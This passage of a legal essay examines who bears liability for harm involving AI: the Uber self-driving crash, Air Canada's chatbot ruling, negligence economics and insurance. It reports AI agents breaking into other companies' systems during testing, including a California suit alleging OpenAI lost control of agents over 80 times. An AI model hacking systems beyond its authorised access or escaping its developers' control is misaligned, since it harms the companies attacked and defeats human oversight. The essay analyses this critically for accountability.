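In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe the withdrawal and the delay of "meaningful enforcement" to 2027–2028 as part of a "regulatory retreat". They are right about the high-risk rules, but the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in November in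 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The withdrawal matters most to people harmed by careless use of a sound product, because they must rely on national law and may have to prove what went wrong inside a system they cannot examine.

| Law | Does it depend on the label "AI"? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | December 2027 or August 2028 |
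| California's frontier model law | Yes, and on computing power | January 2026 |
| EU product liability directive | No | 9 December 2026 |
| Negligence | No | Long established |

A negligence claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In California, everyone is responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", according to the Legislature's analysis of *AB 316*. Lawyers suing AI companies use such general rules freely. The complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) lists negligence and strict product liability. Florida's suit over ChatGPT rests on negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site.

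### The nearest human takes the blame

General law can still put responsibility in the wrong place, for example on the human nearest to an automated system. Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because blaming them protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes.

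The fatal crash of an Uber test car is a good case for checking the idea. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself at about 43 miles an hour, with one operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in November 2019 that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time it changed the category, so it could not predict that she was moving into the car's path. It never identified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it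 to wait one second in such situations, so that it would not react violently to false alarms, and to leave emergency braking to the operator. Scott and Yampolskiy repeated a different account, in which the software dismissed Herzberg as a false positive.

The car was travelling at 43 miles an hour (19.2 metres a second) and was about 23 metres from Herzberg when the software detected the danger. If it had braked at once at 7 metres per second squared, instead of waiting one second, it would have reached her at √(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 23), or about 7 metres a second. That is roughly 15 miles an hour, compared with the actual 39, and she might well have survived. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

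The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut each car's crew from two people to one. It filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's lack of oversight and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk.

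Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. A year later a county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Elish's idea fits the outcome better than it fits Vasquez's conduct. Vasquez had a brake, a steering wheel and one main task, and an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash, so she was partly at fault. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber removed the second person, turned off the backup brake and then hardly checked whether the remaining operator was watching. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who had the least power over those decisions. Medsker and Virmani argue that calling a system "autonomous" draws scrutiny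 away from human decisions. The Tempe prosecution did concern a human decision, but it was the last one before the crash rather than Uber's earlier ones.

### A company that blamed its chatbot

Air Canada tried to pass the blame in the other direction. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Another page on the site, which the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

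Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024 the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

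Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The ruling would have been the same whether the chatbot was a language model that invented the policy or a simple script that somebody had failed to update. The airline would also have been liable if an employee had given Moffatt the same advice over the phone. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but the reasoning is ordinary and other judges could easily adopt it.

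California has since enacted a similar rule. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault. A company could therefore no longer argue as Air Canada did, but it could still argue "user error", as Amazon did, if the user worked for somebody else.

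This statute depends on the label "AI" only to stop defendants from using that label as an excuse. A defendant would gain nothing by arguing that its software was not AI, because blaming ordinary software was never a defence.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he said at a press conference (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). In his complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, he rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them without the protections it builds into public versions, missed warning signs in the weeks before the break-in, and learned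 of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. OpenAI had told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the company's spokesman as saying that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since July to understand and correct such behaviour. The spokesman cited technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions. All of this came after the break-in, so it is relevant to whether a court needs to order changes now, but much less to whether OpenAI was careful enough before.

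Similar accidents at other laboratories give a developer a better defence. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Anthropic's models had breached three companies' systems since April and that a Meta model had hacked another company during security testing. If several competent developers had the same kind of accident, reasonable care may not have been enough to prevent it. But common practice has never been a complete defence in American law. In 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugboats carried them. It is also hard to call a risk unforeseeable when every laboratory has identified it.

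The complaint rests on unfair competition and public nuisance law rather than negligence. The unfair competition claim depends largely on whether OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and isolation were true, which a court can decide without knowing why the agents acted as they did. For the nuisance claim, Bonta has to show a continuing danger to the public. He asks the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits. A nonprofit had already sued over the break-in in September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue, so a court may never hear a negligence claim from the company the agents attacked. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

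### Whether unpredictability is an excuse

In the complaint, Bonta calls the attack foreseeable and also says that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". These claims are compatible. A parent who leaves a toddler alone in a kitchen cannot predict whether he will reach for a knife or a pan, but can predict trouble. Negligence generally depends on whether a careful person would have foreseen this kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen.

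Suppose agents in a round of tests could break into another company's systems in 100 different ways, each with a probability of 0.02%. An engineer could reasonably dismiss any one of them, but the probability that at least one happens is about 2%. A developer that knows its agents often do unexpected things has good reason to estimate this overall probability, even if it cannot list the ways.

American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Let a break-in cost its victims $50 million:

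| Developer's choice | Cost of the choice | Chance of a break-in | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with no extra safeguards | $0 | 2% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Isolate and monitor the agents | $200,000 | 0.5% | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Cancel the tests | $3,000,000 | 0% | $0 | $3,000,000 |

If safeguards cost $200,000 and prevent $750,000 of expected harm, a developer who omits them is negligent. The AI system's unpredictability strengthens the case for negligence here, because it is the reason the safeguards are worth buying.

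Negligence law helps a developer that isolated and monitored its agents. Even with those precautions, one round of tests in 200 would end in a break-in, but cancelling the tests would cost more than it saved. Because the developer was careful, the victims would bear the $50 million loss themselves. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for such a case.

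In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, proposes applying to advanced AI the strict liability that American courts apply to blasting with dynamite, where some danger remains however careful everyone is. The company would pay for the harm whatever precautions it had taken, and juries would not have to interpret the latest research to decide what reasonable care means. Porcaro admits that courts have usually reserved this doctrine for physical harm, whereas data theft is a financial loss. His rule would also require somebody to decide which models are "advanced".

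Porcaro calls the Hugging Face break-in a "perfect example", but he also writes that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. If so, the case cannot show that care would have failed to prevent the break-in, and ordinary negligence would fit it well. A similar accident at a laboratory with excellent safeguards would be much stronger evidence for his view.

The date of each loss of control also matters. If OpenAI knew of dozens before July, they are strong evidence that it should have expected another. If most happened or came to light afterwards, they are much stronger evidence of the danger now than of what OpenAI should have known then. Bonta complains that the company has refused to give details about them.

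Unpredictability is a better defence where a law requires intent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) considers whether a company could be liable under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when the "actor" is an autonomous agent. The Act's main offences require someone to access a computer intentionally or knowingly. A prosecutor would have to show that a person had that state of mind, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face.

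### Why insurers care about the cause

Insurers have to decide before an accident happens whether their contracts treat AI failures as ordinary ones. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most of the risk from AI agents falls under "silent coverage", meaning general policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers, so they stand to gain from a market for separate AI policies. But their description of the contracts is plausible, because cyber insurance went through a similar period of ambiguity.

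If the dairy's insurance policy excluded losses "caused by AI", the insurer would blame the camera to avoid paying, and the dairy would blame the job cuts to get its claim paid. Both contributed to the cut lip, so a court would have to choose between them unless the contract said how to treat an accident with several causes. If a company had publicly blamed its AI to protect its managers, its insurer could then use that statement to deny the claim.

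Insurers also need to know whether a fault could cause losses for many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses come from separate mistakes, such as one company's badly set permissions, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the companies use the same model and the losses come from a defect in that model, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then $1 billion in one year. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but only the first is easy to insure. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments.

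Ordinary software creates the same danger when many companies share it, so the danger does not depend on machine learning. But the distinction between a customer's mistake and a model's defect, which had no practical use in Amazon's press statement defending Kiro, is useful to insurers. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model suppliers until they can measure that risk better.

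They also recommend that insurers require structured forensic reports before settling major claims. A policyholder waiting for several million dollars would have a strong reason to release its logs.
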